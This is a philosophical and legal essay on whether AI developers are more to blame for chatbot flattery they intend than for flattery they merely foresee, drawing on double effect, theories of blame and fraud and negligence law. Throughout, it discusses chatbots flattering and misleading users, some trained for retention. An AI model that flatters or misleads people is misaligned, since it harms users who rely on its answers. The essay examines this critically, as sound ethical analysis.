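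Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, identifies a difficulty for defenders of the doctrine who apply it to people's actual intentions and explain it, as Quinn did, by the objectionable reasons on which some people act. People can also do acceptable things for such reasons. If acting for such reasons is always wrong, the doctrine condemns some acts that its defenders wanted to allow.

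### Whether one principle explains the examples

Much of the support for double effect comes from pairs of examples. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, killing one person to save five, but may not save the five by pushing a large man into its path. The usual explanation is that hitting the large man would be a means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

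Thomson adds a stretch of track that loops the side track back to the main one. If diverted, the trolley will now kill the five from the other direction unless it hits the one person and stops. Hitting that person has become a means, yet Thomson thinks the bystander may still divert the trolley, because an extra bit of track cannot make such a difference. McMahan does not share her intuition. He asks what the bystander should do if she diverts the trolley and then finds that she can free the person on the loop. If she leaves him there because she needs his body to stop the trolley, McMahan sees no important difference between this and pushing the large man.

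Disagreements like this make trolley cases weak evidence for either side. Norcross (2008), a consequentialist, jokes in a discussion of *Intricate Ethics* that Kamm has devised infinitely many of them, since for each one she has another that is more intricate, and says he usually disagrees with her about them. McMahan prefers to rely on a much more widely shared belief, that terrorism is generally wrong while fighting a just war can be right. He thinks philosophers who reject both consequentialism and the relevance of intention still need to explain the difference.

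Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect, argues that its favourite examples do not have a single explanation. She finds a different consideration at work in each:

- Textbooks describe doctors who give dying patients opioids for pain, foreseeing that the drugs will hasten death. Specialists say that properly adjusted doses rarely do this. If a patient would welcome an earlier death, it is not a harm, and what matters is the patient's consent.
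- A parent throws a child from a burning building to save it from certain death. The parent does intend to expose the child to danger, as a way of escaping a greater danger to the same child.
- A soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved the soldier onto it, we would say that they intended the harm as a means. McIntyre concludes that the soldier intends it too, and that double effect does not explain why he may do it.
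- A tactical bomber has duties to warn civilians and to take all feasible precautions. The philosophers' example leaves these duties out, although they affect whether the raid is permissible.

McIntyre also offers a historical explanation of why the examples seem to belong together. A tradition that forbids causing anyone's death needs an exception for each of these cases. Forbidding only intentional killing creates all the exceptions at once, with each death described as a side effect.

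*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* replies that defenders can give different reasons for different cases. Intending a death may be wrong for a different reason than intending a deception, although in both cases people are more closely related to what they intend than to what they foresee. This reply is reasonable, but the principle loses some of its appeal, because a defender can no longer apply a verdict about bombing directly to deception and instead has to explain what is especially bad about intending someone to hold a false belief.

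If McIntyre is right, a developer who foresaw the flattery cannot justify the training run just by showing that the flattery was a side effect. The developer has to show which consideration makes the harm acceptable. The burning building is a poor comparison because flattery does not usually save the user from a greater danger. Consent can justify harm to a patient who has discussed an operation with a surgeon, but a user who thinks the chatbot is giving an independent opinion has not consented to being flattered. The bomber's duties to warn people and take precautions are closer to what we would ask of a developer.

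### Why aiming at a harm might be worse

The defenders' replies so far mostly answer objections, but defenders also need to explain why intention should matter. Thomas Nagel gave the best-known explanation in the lectures published as *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979). He imagines that you have crashed your car on a deserted road and your friends are badly hurt. You find a house with a car, but the frightened woman who lives there locks herself in the bathroom and will not tell you where the keys are. You could make her tell you by twisting her grandchild's arm.

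If you twist a child's arm to carry out a plan, the child's pain has to guide what you do. If the child doesn't cry out, you must twist harder, because too little pain means the plan is failing. Nagel thinks this reverses the normal role of pain, because the badness of the pain ought to be a reason to stop it, and you are treating it as something to produce and maintain. Someone who foresees pain as a side effect may cause just as much of it, but has no reason to keep it going.

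A developer that aims at flattery must treat more accurate answers as a fault whenever they reduce the flattery. A critic can object that a developer that only foresees the flattery also gives too little weight to the falsehood, since it goes ahead with the training run. Nagel's defenders can answer that ignoring a reason, or giving it too little weight, is different from reversing it. The developer that aims at flattery reverses the reason against misleading answers by counting them as successes, while the other developer can still count them as faults.

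Ralph Wedgwood argues in *Defending Double Effect* (2011) that there is normally a stronger reason against an act when a bad effect is intended than against an otherwise similar act when it is not. He explains this by saying that we are more fully involved, as agents, in what we intend. This makes the principle a matter of degree, so a large enough benefit might justify even an intended deception. A consequentialist will ask why deeper involvement should strengthen the reason, and may suspect that Wedgwood has only redescribed the claim he wants to explain. People who think that killing is worse than letting die have less reason to be suspicious, because they already accept that the way we are involved in a harm can matter.

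Joshua Stuchlik looks for the explanation in our relations with other people. His book on double effect, *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), proposes that we owe every human being a standard of concern and goodwill, which he calls solidarity. In a summary, Stuchlik (2022) explains that someone who intentionally harms a person departs from solidarity by expressing a desire to bring the harm about. Someone who only foresees the harm departs from it when they are reckless. Solidarity therefore supports both the prohibition on intentional harm and the duties of proportionality and due care.

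A clear advantage of Stuchlik's account is that it explains why a developer who foresees the flattery must do something about it, without adding a separate rule about precautions. A company that skips a cheap test because it does not much care what happens to users fails to show them solidarity, even if it never wanted to deceive them. But Bennett's terror bomber is a difficulty for the account's explanation of intended harm. He wants the deaths only for their effect on morale and would gladly do without them. A developer who aims at the flattery might likewise be fond of its users and wish it could keep them some other way. Stuchlik has to say that wanting a harm purely as a means still expresses ill will, which is close to the point in dispute.

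Moschella defends double effect as part of the Catholic natural law tradition. She holds that choosing to damage a basic human good, such as life or knowledge, sets a person's will against that good, even if they do so with regret. She also argues that nobody can avoid every harmful side effect, because every choice neglects some good that another choice would have served. But people can always refrain from intending harm, so an absolute rule against intending it is at least possible to obey. For example, a developer can always refuse to aim at false beliefs, even though it cannot train a chatbot that never misleads anyone. This argument explains why an absolute rule would have to concern intentions, but it has less force against consequentialists, who do not want an absolute rule.

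### Whether the aim changes what a developer does

Nagel's explanation also implies a difference in conduct. Suppose each developer must choose between three versions of its model and picks the one that scores highest by its own standards. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a careful developer subtracts half a point for each point of flattery, an indifferent one ignores flattery, and one that aims at flattery adds half a point for each point of it.

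| Version | Usefulness | Flattery | Careful developer's score | Indifferent developer's score | Aiming developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| B | 82 | 20 | 72 | 82 | 92 |
| C | 78 | 40 | 58 | 78 | 98 |

The careful developer releases A, the indifferent one releases B, and the one that aims to flatter releases C, even though C is the least useful. The developers also differ over time, since Bratman's account of intention implies that only the one that aims to flatter will adjust its training to restore flattery that has fallen. Real companies update their models constantly, so an aim to flatter is likely to cause more false beliefs in the long run.

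Consequentialists can accept all of this. They can say that the training programme of a developer who aims at dishonesty is worse because its expected results are worse, and that the developer's intention is a useful warning of those results. Bennett makes essentially this reply about a civilian who survives a bombing raid. The terror bomber has reason to bomb him again and the tactical bomber does not, but this matters only if the first bomb might have failed to kill him. Bennett adds that the tactical bomber also works hard to stay on a course that leads to the civilian's death, by evading the defences and repairing his bombsight.

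To separate the two interpretations, suppose the aiming developer has no opportunity to adjust anything. If version C were the only one available and nobody could change it after release, all three developers would make the same choice between releasing it and releasing nothing. Those who think the aiming developer would still act impermissibly must believe, as Nagel does, that being guided by a harm is wrong in itself. Those who no longer sense a difference were probably using the intention to predict what the developer would do later. The difference in conduct is strong evidence that intentions matter in practice, but it does not favour the principle over consequentialism, since both predict it.

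Intentions are also an imperfect guide to results, because the developer with the worse aim could sometimes mislead fewer people. A developer that aims at flattery wants it to bring people back, and very obvious flattery can put them off, as users' reactions to the GPT-4o update showed. That developer may therefore measure flattery closely and reduce it when it becomes embarrassing. An indifferent developer lacks that reason to measure it and might let it rise further.

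*Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) argues that, whatever we think about individuals, we have very good reasons to deny that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm matters in itself when a state acts. A large developer resembles a state in that it sets a general policy for millions of people who had no part in making it. Its managers may also approve the same training run for different reasons. If half of them want the model to be useful and half want it to flatter users, it seems strange that the permissibility of the run should depend on whose reasons count as the company's.

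### What each view asks of the foreseeing developer

Suppose that releasing a model would produce 100 units of benefit and 40 units of harm from false beliefs. Consequentialists count the foreseen harm in full, subtract 40 from 100, and conclude that releasing the model is better than releasing nothing. They would reach the same conclusion if the developer intended the false beliefs.

A version of double effect that gives intended harm three times the weight of foreseen harm would treat the two developers differently. The foreseeing developer would still have a net benefit of 60 units, but the aiming developer would have 100 minus 120, or −20, and could not release the model. The traditional version would forbid the aiming developer's release without any calculation. In this example, all three views permit the foreseeing developer's release if it has no better option, and they disagree only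 about the aiming developer. Giving extra weight to intended harm does not reduce the weight of foreseen harm.

Developers usually have other options. If the developer could release a milder version with 95 units of benefit and 10 of harm, consequentialists would require it to do so, because the net benefit would be 85 rather than 60. Double effect would also require this, since a developer must look for less harmful ways to achieve the same good. But suppose the milder version produced only 75 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Consequentialists would still require it, because its net benefit of 65 is higher than 60, although a quarter of the original benefit would be lost. Defenders of double effect ask the developer to give up some benefit to reduce the harm, but they need not ask for this much. Rejecting the moral importance of intention can therefore make the rules stricter for a developer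 who only foresees dishonesty.

Moschella's version would test the release differently. She interprets proportionality as a requirement of fairness, not as a sum of benefits and harms, and asks whether the people who impose a risk would accept it if they had to bear it themselves. In her example, commanders considering whether to bomb a target near foreign civilians should ask whether they would also bomb it if their own captured soldiers were nearby. A developer could ask whether it would let its own researchers rely on the flattering model to check their results. If it would insist on a more honest version for them, it is treating its users unfairly, even though it does not aim to mislead anyone.

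## How much blame foresight and intention each carry

Suppose the developer that foresaw but did not intend its model's dishonesty could have released a milder version at a modest sacrifice. By not doing so, it acted wrongly, as did the developer that intended the dishonesty, and the principle of double effect no longer justifies its choice. Its users might still blame it less because it never wanted to mislead them. Whether they should depends on whether people deserve blame for the harm they knowingly cause or for their reasons for causing it.

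### Sidgwick's claim and Anscombe's attack on it

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, proposes that in exact moral or legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argues that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad consequence by pleading that they did not desire it, either for its own sake or as a means, because they knew it came with what they wanted and chose both. In his terms, a developer that foresaw the flattery intended it, and differs only in motive from a developer that aimed at it. A man who commits perjury to save a benefactor's life has a good motive but a wrong intention, and a developer that misleads some people to help others is in a similar position.

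Sidgwick's claim that not wanting a harm does not remove responsibility for it still leaves some room for judging the person less harshly. He accepts that people commonly think motives make actions better or worse, although he holds that right and wrong, strictly speaking, depend on intentions.

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, attributes the stronger claim to him. She calls his definition of intention "obviously incorrect" and restates the thesis without it: if a person can foresee an effect of their action, not intending it makes no difference to their responsibility for it. Her counterexample is a man who supports a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he no longer wanted to pay, and also bad to stop in order to force someone else to do something, however admirable. Now suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he could not support the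 child. Anscombe thinks the thesis would lead him astray in four steps:

1. He is as responsible for the child's loss if he goes to prison as he would be if he abandoned the child on purpose.
2. He must therefore weigh the disgraceful act against abandoning a child. The disgraceful act may well be less vicious, so he will be inclined to do it.
3. Once he reasons like this, only expected consequences count, and he can justify far more disgraceful acts as long as he expects no great harm from them.
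4. If his forecast turns out to be wrong, he can say that he did not foresee the harm and so is not responsible for it.

A defender of Sidgwick can resist the second step by separating answerability from blame. The man owes an explanation for the child's loss either way, but he has a much better one if he went to prison rather than do something disgraceful. Anscombe would ask what makes that explanation better if intention doesn't matter, and a consequentialist could only point to the results. The fourth step is weaker because Anscombe's own restatement covers effects that a person *can* foresee, so someone who should have seen the harm coming has no excuse. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, also criticizes her account of Sidgwick's view of intention and her grasp of the history of utilitarianism.

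Anscombe holds instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions and get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, but are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions. If releasing the chatbot was a good action, the developer is not responsible for the flattery. If it was a bad action, the developer is responsible for all the harm, including harm it never foresaw, and gets no credit for the programmers who got working code. In both cases, the fact that the developer did not aim at the harm does not reduce its blame.

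Anscombe's view then depends on which actions are good. A bus company that knowingly runs buses with worn brakes gets people to work, but most of us would hold it responsible for a crash. Anscombe's defenders can answer that running such buses is a bad action. That seems right, but the action is bad partly because of a foreseen side effect, so this answer brings them much closer to Sidgwick.

### Scanlon on what an action means

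In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that an agent's reasons rarely settle whether an action is permissible but do affect how we should respond to the agent. Lillehammer explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) that Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect appeals to people because they confuse whether someone may do something with whether that person decided well. If you break a promise for selfish reasons, the act is normally wrong because you promised, while your selfishness is a fault in how you decided.

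For Scanlon, an action's meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reason they had. Jack's and Jill's visits to their grandmother were both permissible but had different meanings.

Intentions can still affect permissibility indirectly. One of Scanlon's examples is a person who pretends to care about a rich relative's health to benefit from the will. This is wrong because it misleads the relative about the person's reasons. A developer does something similar if it advertises its chatbot as a friend that wants the best for users while training it to keep them talking. A developer that trained its chatbot to be helpful would at least be truthful about its own aims if it used the same slogan.

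On Scanlon's account, a person is blameworthy if their reasons for acting reveal attitudes that impair their relations with others. Blaming them means changing your own attitude to them in response, as when you stop confiding in a friend who has deceived you. The account is easy to apply to companies, because users can stop trusting a company without deciding whether it has feelings.

The case for blaming the foreseeing developer less therefore need not rely on double effect. Both developers acted wrongly, because each caused false beliefs that it could have prevented. But the aiming developer treated people's willingness to believe flattery as a reason to go ahead, while the foreseeing developer treated their false beliefs as a reason against going ahead and gave it too little weight. Users who learn what the aiming developer did have reason to doubt everything it tells them, including any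 promise to fix the problem. They might sensibly believe such a promise from the foreseeing developer, though they have reason to doubt its priorities.

This argument assumes that the developer who foresaw the false beliefs treated them as a drawback. A developer may instead have ignored them, and its users would then have almost as much reason to stop trusting it as if it had intended them.

Lillehammer doubts that meaning and permissibility are as separate as Scanlon thinks. In his example, someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but the speaker tells it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks the speaker's reason makes this wrong, and that the reason is part of what makes it an act of humiliation. If deceiving likewise requires an intention to deceive, then the developer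 who aims at deception has committed a kind of wrong that the developer who only foresees it has not, and the difference between them is larger than Scanlon allows.

Scanlon denies that an act's permissibility depends on the intention behind it, partly because he thinks permission concerns options we can choose between, and we cannot simply choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer replies that we also choose means by judging what we have reason to do, so the argument would imply that nothing we do as a means could be impermissible. Scanlon's argument seems even weaker for a company, because a board can vote to stop counting daily return visits as a goal, which changes what its product teams treat as a reason.

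Other critics think Scanlon's account of blame is too mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) quotes R. Jay Wallace's complaint that it "leaves the blame out of blame", because revising a relationship need not involve reproach. Someone who moves to a cheaper chatbot has changed their relationship with the old developer without blaming it. Angela Smith suggests that such a change is blame only when it is a form of protest, which would distinguish boycotting a developer from switching to save money. George Sher objects that we also blame strangers, such as car thieves, with whom we had no relationship to impair. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another. Developers and users have a more definite relationship anyway, because developers invite users to rely on their chatbots' answers.

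### Blame as a response to disregard

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) thinks we demand some degree of goodwill or regard from other people, and resent them when they fail to show it. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident while trying to help you, out of contempt or out of malice. But you will normally resent contempt or malice in a way that you do not resent the accident.

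Strawson mentions contemptuous disregard alongside malice without ranking the two. A developer that expects to mislead people, but doesn't think the matter worth discussing and carries on because stopping would be inconvenient, shows this kind of disregard even though it has no wish to hurt anyone.

Some excuses work by showing that someone could cause an injury and still have proper regard for the person injured. Strawson's examples include "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "It was the only way". A developer that foresaw the dishonesty can truthfully say that it did not mean to mislead anyone, but not that it had not realized it would. Its lack of intention is therefore only a partial excuse, and it also needs to show that it had no acceptable alternative.

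Strawson's account also suggests why people treat foreseen harms and foreseen benefits differently. He notes that we are not grateful for a benefit someone gave us incidentally while pursuing another aim. Yet we may well resent an incidental harm, because regard for others requires people not to harm them without good reason but does not require people to aim at every benefit. This could partly explain Knobe's finding that people more often called a side effect of a chairman's decision intentional when it was harmful than when it was helpful.

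Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that equally wrong acts can deserve different amounts of blame. A person who is rude to colleagues because they are stressed by grave news may deserve less blame than a genius who is rude out of indifference to "lesser minds", even if neither wants to hurt anyone. A charity that rushes out an imperfect chatbot during an epidemic, because people urgently need medical information, is like the person under stress. A company that thinks anyone foolish enough to believe a chatbot deserves what they get is more like the genius. The charity and the company both foresee that they will mislead people and don't intend to, but the company deserves much more blame.

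Indifference can also mean not noticing. Lillehammer separates being unaware of a colleague's pain from being aware of it and not caring. A developer that expects its chatbot to flatter users can be indifferent only by not caring. A developer that has never thought to check may be unaware. Ingram's *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy* draws on Arpaly's work to discuss the view that such negligence is blameworthy if it reflects a lack of moral concern. Forgetting one test among hundreds may not reflect such a lack, but never asking whether the chatbot's advice is any good probably does.

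### Whether indifference can be as bad as intention

Suppose that releasing a flattering model would do 10 units of harm. One developer, who wants users to return, is reluctant to cause this harm but counts it as only 6 units, and goes ahead because return visits are worth 8 to it. Another developer wants the model to be more helpful and is indifferent to the harm. It counts the harm as 0 and goes ahead for a minor improvement worth 1.

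The retention developer undervalued the harm by 4 units and the indifferent developer by 10. If the retention developer always counts 60% of the harm, it would have stopped once the harm reached about 13 units, while the indifferent developer would not have stopped at any level. The indifferent developer is the more dangerous company to deal with, even though only the retention developer used flattery as a means.

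Nagel or Quinn could reply that this covers only one kind of disregard. The retention developer also exploited people's mistakes for its own purposes, and feeling some concern for them does not cancel that. This seems a fair reason to blame it more, but it does not show that the extra blame always outweighs the difference in concern. Indifference could therefore be as bad as a reluctant intention, or worse. A developer that is both indifferent to its users and willing to exploit them would be worse than either.

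Sarch (2023), in *Too Objective for Culpability*, favours measuring culpability by the insufficient regard shown in the action itself, not by all the insufficient regard that drove the person to act. An engineer who makes one slightly flattering chatbot would then be culpable only for the insufficient regard that modest act shows, however much the engineer hates its users. On a view like this, a developer who aims at dishonesty and one who only foresees it would tend to be closer in culpability if their training runs were identical.

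### Risks and reasons

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan offer a simpler way to compare intention with foresight. In *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of their criminal law book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they tie culpability to acts that show insufficient concern for others' legally protected interests. As Simons summarizes their test in *Retributivism Refined*, people act recklessly if the risks they believe they are imposing are clearly unjustifiable given their reasons for imposing them.

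Simons's *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (2014) sets out the more common ranking, in which a purpose to cause harm is worst, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Alexander and Ferzan would replace this ranking with a single test, based on the risks a person thought they were imposing and their reasons for doing so. The test also covers someone who intends harm, since they typically think they might succeed and have a bad reason for trying. The proposal is about criminal guilt, but the test also makes sense for moral blame.

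Suppose each misled person loses one unit. The fraudulent phone seller thinks its lie has a 5% chance of fooling 10,000 customers, so it expects to do 500 units of harm, none of them justified. A helpfulness developer is 90% sure that its release will mislead 10,000 users, but the release will also bring benefits worth 6,000 units. The developer expects to do 9,000 units of harm, and the benefits could justify only 6,000 of them. By this crude measure, the developer is six times as culpable as the fraudster, even though it only foresees the harm. The measure may be unfair to the developer, because it adds no blame for the fraudster's wish to cheat people, and perhaps it should. Even so, a large enough foreseen risk could carry more blame than a small intended one.

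Because the test depends on what a person believes, it can be lenient. Simons describes a driver who speeds around a blind curve, confident of being able to stop in time. Alexander and Ferzan would not punish this driver, however unreasonable the confidence. They would presumably also excuse a developer that sincerely believed its safeguards would prevent flattery, even if it had no evidence for this. That may be a wise limit on punishment, but the view that Ingram examines seems better as an account of moral blame, because theirs excuses a company that was too confident in its own work to test it.

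The size of the risk also depends on what else the agent could have done. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines responsibility by what an agent caused and what it believed about the alternatives, without mentioning intention. In Beckers's version, agents should minimize the probability of a bad outcome and, where possible, the probability that they themselves will cause it. If a developer thinks its release will mislead 20% of users and a milder version would mislead 5%, 15 percentage points of the risk are avoidable. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on matters such as how burdensome it would have been to act differently.

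Beckers's account also helps answer the excuse that users would otherwise have gone to a more flattering competitor. He discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, yet both are clearly responsible for it. Two developers that would each have misled the same person are in much the same position.

### The four developers compared

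The table applies these accounts to the four developers from the discussion of means and side effects. None of these philosophers wrote about chatbots, so the ratings are rough. Sidgwick has no column because he holds people responsible for what they foresee but doesn't say how much blame they deserve.

| Developer and circumstances | Anscombe | Scanlon | Strawson and Arpaly | Alexander and Ferzan |
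|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: thinks flattery possible, tests for it and reduces it | None | None | None | None |
| Helpfulness: almost certain of flattery, ignores a cheap remedy | High | Medium | High | High |
| Retention: almost certain of flattery, removes the most dangerous kinds | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Retention: almost certain of flattery, takes no precautions | High | High | High | High |
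| Fraudulent: thinks few customers will believe the lie, takes no precautions | High | High | High | Medium |
| Research: closed experiment with willing participants | None | None | None | None |

The accounts disagree most about whether the retention developer that took precautions is worse than the helpfulness developer that ignored an easy remedy. On Scanlon's account, the retention developer is probably worse, because it treated people's false beliefs as a reason in favour of the release. On accounts based on regard or risk, the helpfulness developer can be worse, because the retention developer at least tried to protect people. Anscombe's rating for the helpfulness developer depends on accepting that ignoring an easy remedy makes the release a bad action.

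Suppose two developers expect the same harm with the same certainty, take the same precautions and produce the same benefits, but only one intends the harm. On most of these accounts, the one that intends it is still more to blame because its reasons are worse, though the difference shrinks as the other developer's indifference grows. There is therefore a good case that a developer that expected flattery but didn't aim at it is less to blame than a fraudster that behaved just as badly in every other respect, though it isn't necessarily less to blame than every developer that aimed at flattery.

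OpenAI's launch of the HH update falls between the two helpfulness cases, because the company seems to have suspected the flattery but not been sure of it, and took only some precautions. If managers had chosen HH knowing that flattery was bringing users back, OpenAI would look more like the retention developer, but nobody has shown that they knew this.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Alexander and Ferzan make blame depend on the risks that someone actually had in mind. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) apply a stricter standard to companies whose civilian AI systems might be used in war. They argue that developers are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, even if they neither intended nor foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. But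 suppose an evil inventor has built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you are not to blame for the death.

According to Trusilo and Danks, developers may escape this responsibility if they take steps to make the bad outcome less likely. They recommend testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, hiding a watermark in the model's internal numbers, and monitoring and reporting the system's use in conflicts. Testing and monitoring would clearly help against sycophancy, but a watermark would do little because it is usually known whose chatbot flattered someone.

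The standard arguably applies more strongly to flattery than to war. An army that adapts a civilian model chooses to do so and shares responsibility for the results. A person who asks a chatbot whether their business plan is sound is using it as the developer hoped. If the chatbot flatters them, the failure is like a hammer's head flying off in normal use, and the developer cannot blame it on misuse.

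Affirmative steps to prevent an outcome do not always remove responsibility for it. If a developer expects its model to mislead a million people and adds a filter that took little effort and reduces this to 900,000, each user is less likely to be misled, but the developer still deserves considerable blame. How far the steps reduce blame should depend on how much more the developer could reasonably have done. A serious attempt that fails should count for more than a token one that happens to work.

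### Disclosure, repair and compensation

Some duties remain even if the developer did nothing wrong. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people wouldn't blame the hiker, but they would think the hiker should pay for the furniture. Likewise, a developer that met every condition of double effect has still benefited at other people's expense, and some of those people got little or nothing from the product.

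Disclosure is the easiest of these duties, and it depends on what the developer knows rather than what it intends. A developer that expects flattery can tell users, before they rely on the chatbot, which kinds of question tend to produce it. If the developer later discovers a bad version, it should say what was wrong and when that version was in use, so that people can reconsider the advice they got. It should also say whether the replacement has the same fault.

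To repair the harm, the developer has to do more than correct the model, because users keep their false beliefs after the old version is gone. A blog post may never reach someone who stopped taking medication after a chatbot praised the decision. If the developer still has the conversations and can search them without violating people's privacy, it could contact those at serious risk. Otherwise it could show a correction to everyone who used the faulty version. It cannot easily reach people whom users treated badly because of the model's answers, such as a friend who never got an apology.

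Compensation is difficult because nobody can be sure which harms the flattery caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users would have stopped a necessary treatment anyway and that flattery raised this to 1,250. The flattery caused 250 of the cases, or 20%, but the developer may be unable to tell which ones. It could pay each person 20% of their loss. Some would receive too much and others too little, but the developer would pay for roughly the total harm it caused.

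Intention matters again when a developer apologizes. Strawson says that asking for forgiveness means acknowledging that others could properly resent the attitude we showed, and repudiating that attitude. A developer that meant to mislead people would have to give up its wish to exploit them. One that only foresaw that people would be misled would have to admit that it cared too little about this, and saying that the result was unintended is not such an admission. Angela Smith argues, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that others may have no grounds for further blaming people who already reproach themselves and are trying to change. A developer that did both could still owe money to a user who lost their savings on a plan its chatbot had called brilliant.

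## How the law treats intended and foreseen deception

A court can make a developer pay for its users' losses without deciding how much blame the developer deserves. Under some rules, the developer is liable only if it intended to cause harm. Under others, knowing that harm would follow counts as intent. Many rules on misleading customers require neither intent nor knowledge.

### When knowledge counts as intention

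Lawyers call a result that someone expects but does not want "obliquely" intended. The term comes from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham called a result directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person merely thought it likely. His example was Sir Walter Tyrrel, who shot King William II of England dead on a hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, knowing he was likely to hit the king, he killed him with an oblique intention. By this definition, if a developer trains a model on human feedback while merely thinking that flattery is a likely result, it obliquely intends the flattery.

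English criminal law now has a stricter test for intention. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son, who died of a fractured skull. Murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury they could find this intention if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. It held that a jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

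Two years later, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins, known as Jodie and Mary. The operation would certainly kill Mary, who depended on Jodie's heart, but without the operation both would die. Two of the three judges thought that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend Mary's death, although nobody wanted it. The court allowed the operation anyway, because saving Jodie justified it. A defender of double effect might have reached the same result by calling Mary's death an unintended side effect.

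The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four grades of fault, which avoids broadening the meaning of "intention". The right-hand column gives examples of each grade involving misleading chatbots.

| Grade | The person's attitude to the harm | A developer in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is their conscious object | Trains its chatbot to mislead customers |
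| Knowledge | They are aware that it is practically certain | Has seen the finished model mislead people and releases it unchanged |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the model misleads people and skips a cheap test |
| Negligence | They should be aware of such a risk but are not | Has never considered whether the model misleads people |

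Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so not every careless release would qualify. Under the Code, killing someone either purposely or knowingly is murder. But someone who helps with another person's crime is an accomplice only if their purpose is to promote it. An engineer who helps with a fraudulent launch, knowing what it is for but not caring whether it succeeds, might therefore escape liability as an accomplice.

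American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, also counts near-certain knowledge as intention. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a woman broke her hip in a fall and said that a five-year-old boy had pulled her chair away as she was about to sit down. The Washington Supreme Court held that the boy would be liable for battery, an intentional wrong, even if he had not wanted to hurt her, as long as he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

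A comment in the American Law Institute's latest restatement of tort law limits this rule to harm to a particular person or to a small group in one place. Without that limit, the rule could cover any developer with millions of users. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misleading each of 10,000 people, the chance that it misleads none of them is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or less than 0.01%, so the developer can be practically certain that it will mislead someone. By the same reasoning, every car manufacturer would intend road deaths. With the limit, a developer that knows only the statistics would usually fall outside the rule. It might not if its staff had read one user's conversations, seen that the chatbot was encouraging a delusion, and let it continue.

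American law separates intention from foresight in some areas, even when the effect is obvious. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that gave veterans priority for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly foresaw the effect on women. The US Supreme Court upheld the law because unconstitutional discrimination required legislators to have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the Court drew a similar distinction between doctors who give dying patients painkillers that may hasten death and doctors who help patients kill themselves.

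### Fraud and misleading customers

The leading English case on fraud, *Derry v Peek* (1889), began with a tramway company's prospectus. The directors wrote that the company had the right to use steam power, but it needed consent from the Board of Trade, which they assumed would be a formality. The Board mostly refused, the company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors.

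In Derry v Peek (1889), an investor lost his fraud claim because the company's directors had honestly believed what they wrote in the prospectus. Lord Herschell explained that a person commits fraud by making a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". The speaker must also intend the hearer to act on the statement, but their motive is irrelevant. A speaker can therefore commit fraud without wanting the hearer to end up with a false belief.

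"Recklessly" here means with indifference to the truth, not to a risk of harm, so the rule covers Frankfurt's bullshitter as well as the liar. A company that advertised its chatbot's "balanced advice" without caring whether the advice was balanced could commit fraud, but not if it honestly believed the advertisement after a sloppy test. The next year, Parliament set a stricter rule for company directors, making them liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

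The law of fraud is harder to apply to what the chatbot itself tells people, because the company usually has no belief about a particular answer. Negligence is easier to apply. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger travelling after a death in the family that they could claim a reduced fare after booking. Nobody argued that the airline wanted to misinform its customers, but a tribunal in British Columbia held it liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

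Since 1983 the US Federal Trade Commission has treated a practice as deceptive under consumer protection law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or was careless. Many states have similar laws, although some require proof of knowledge for certain claims or penalties.

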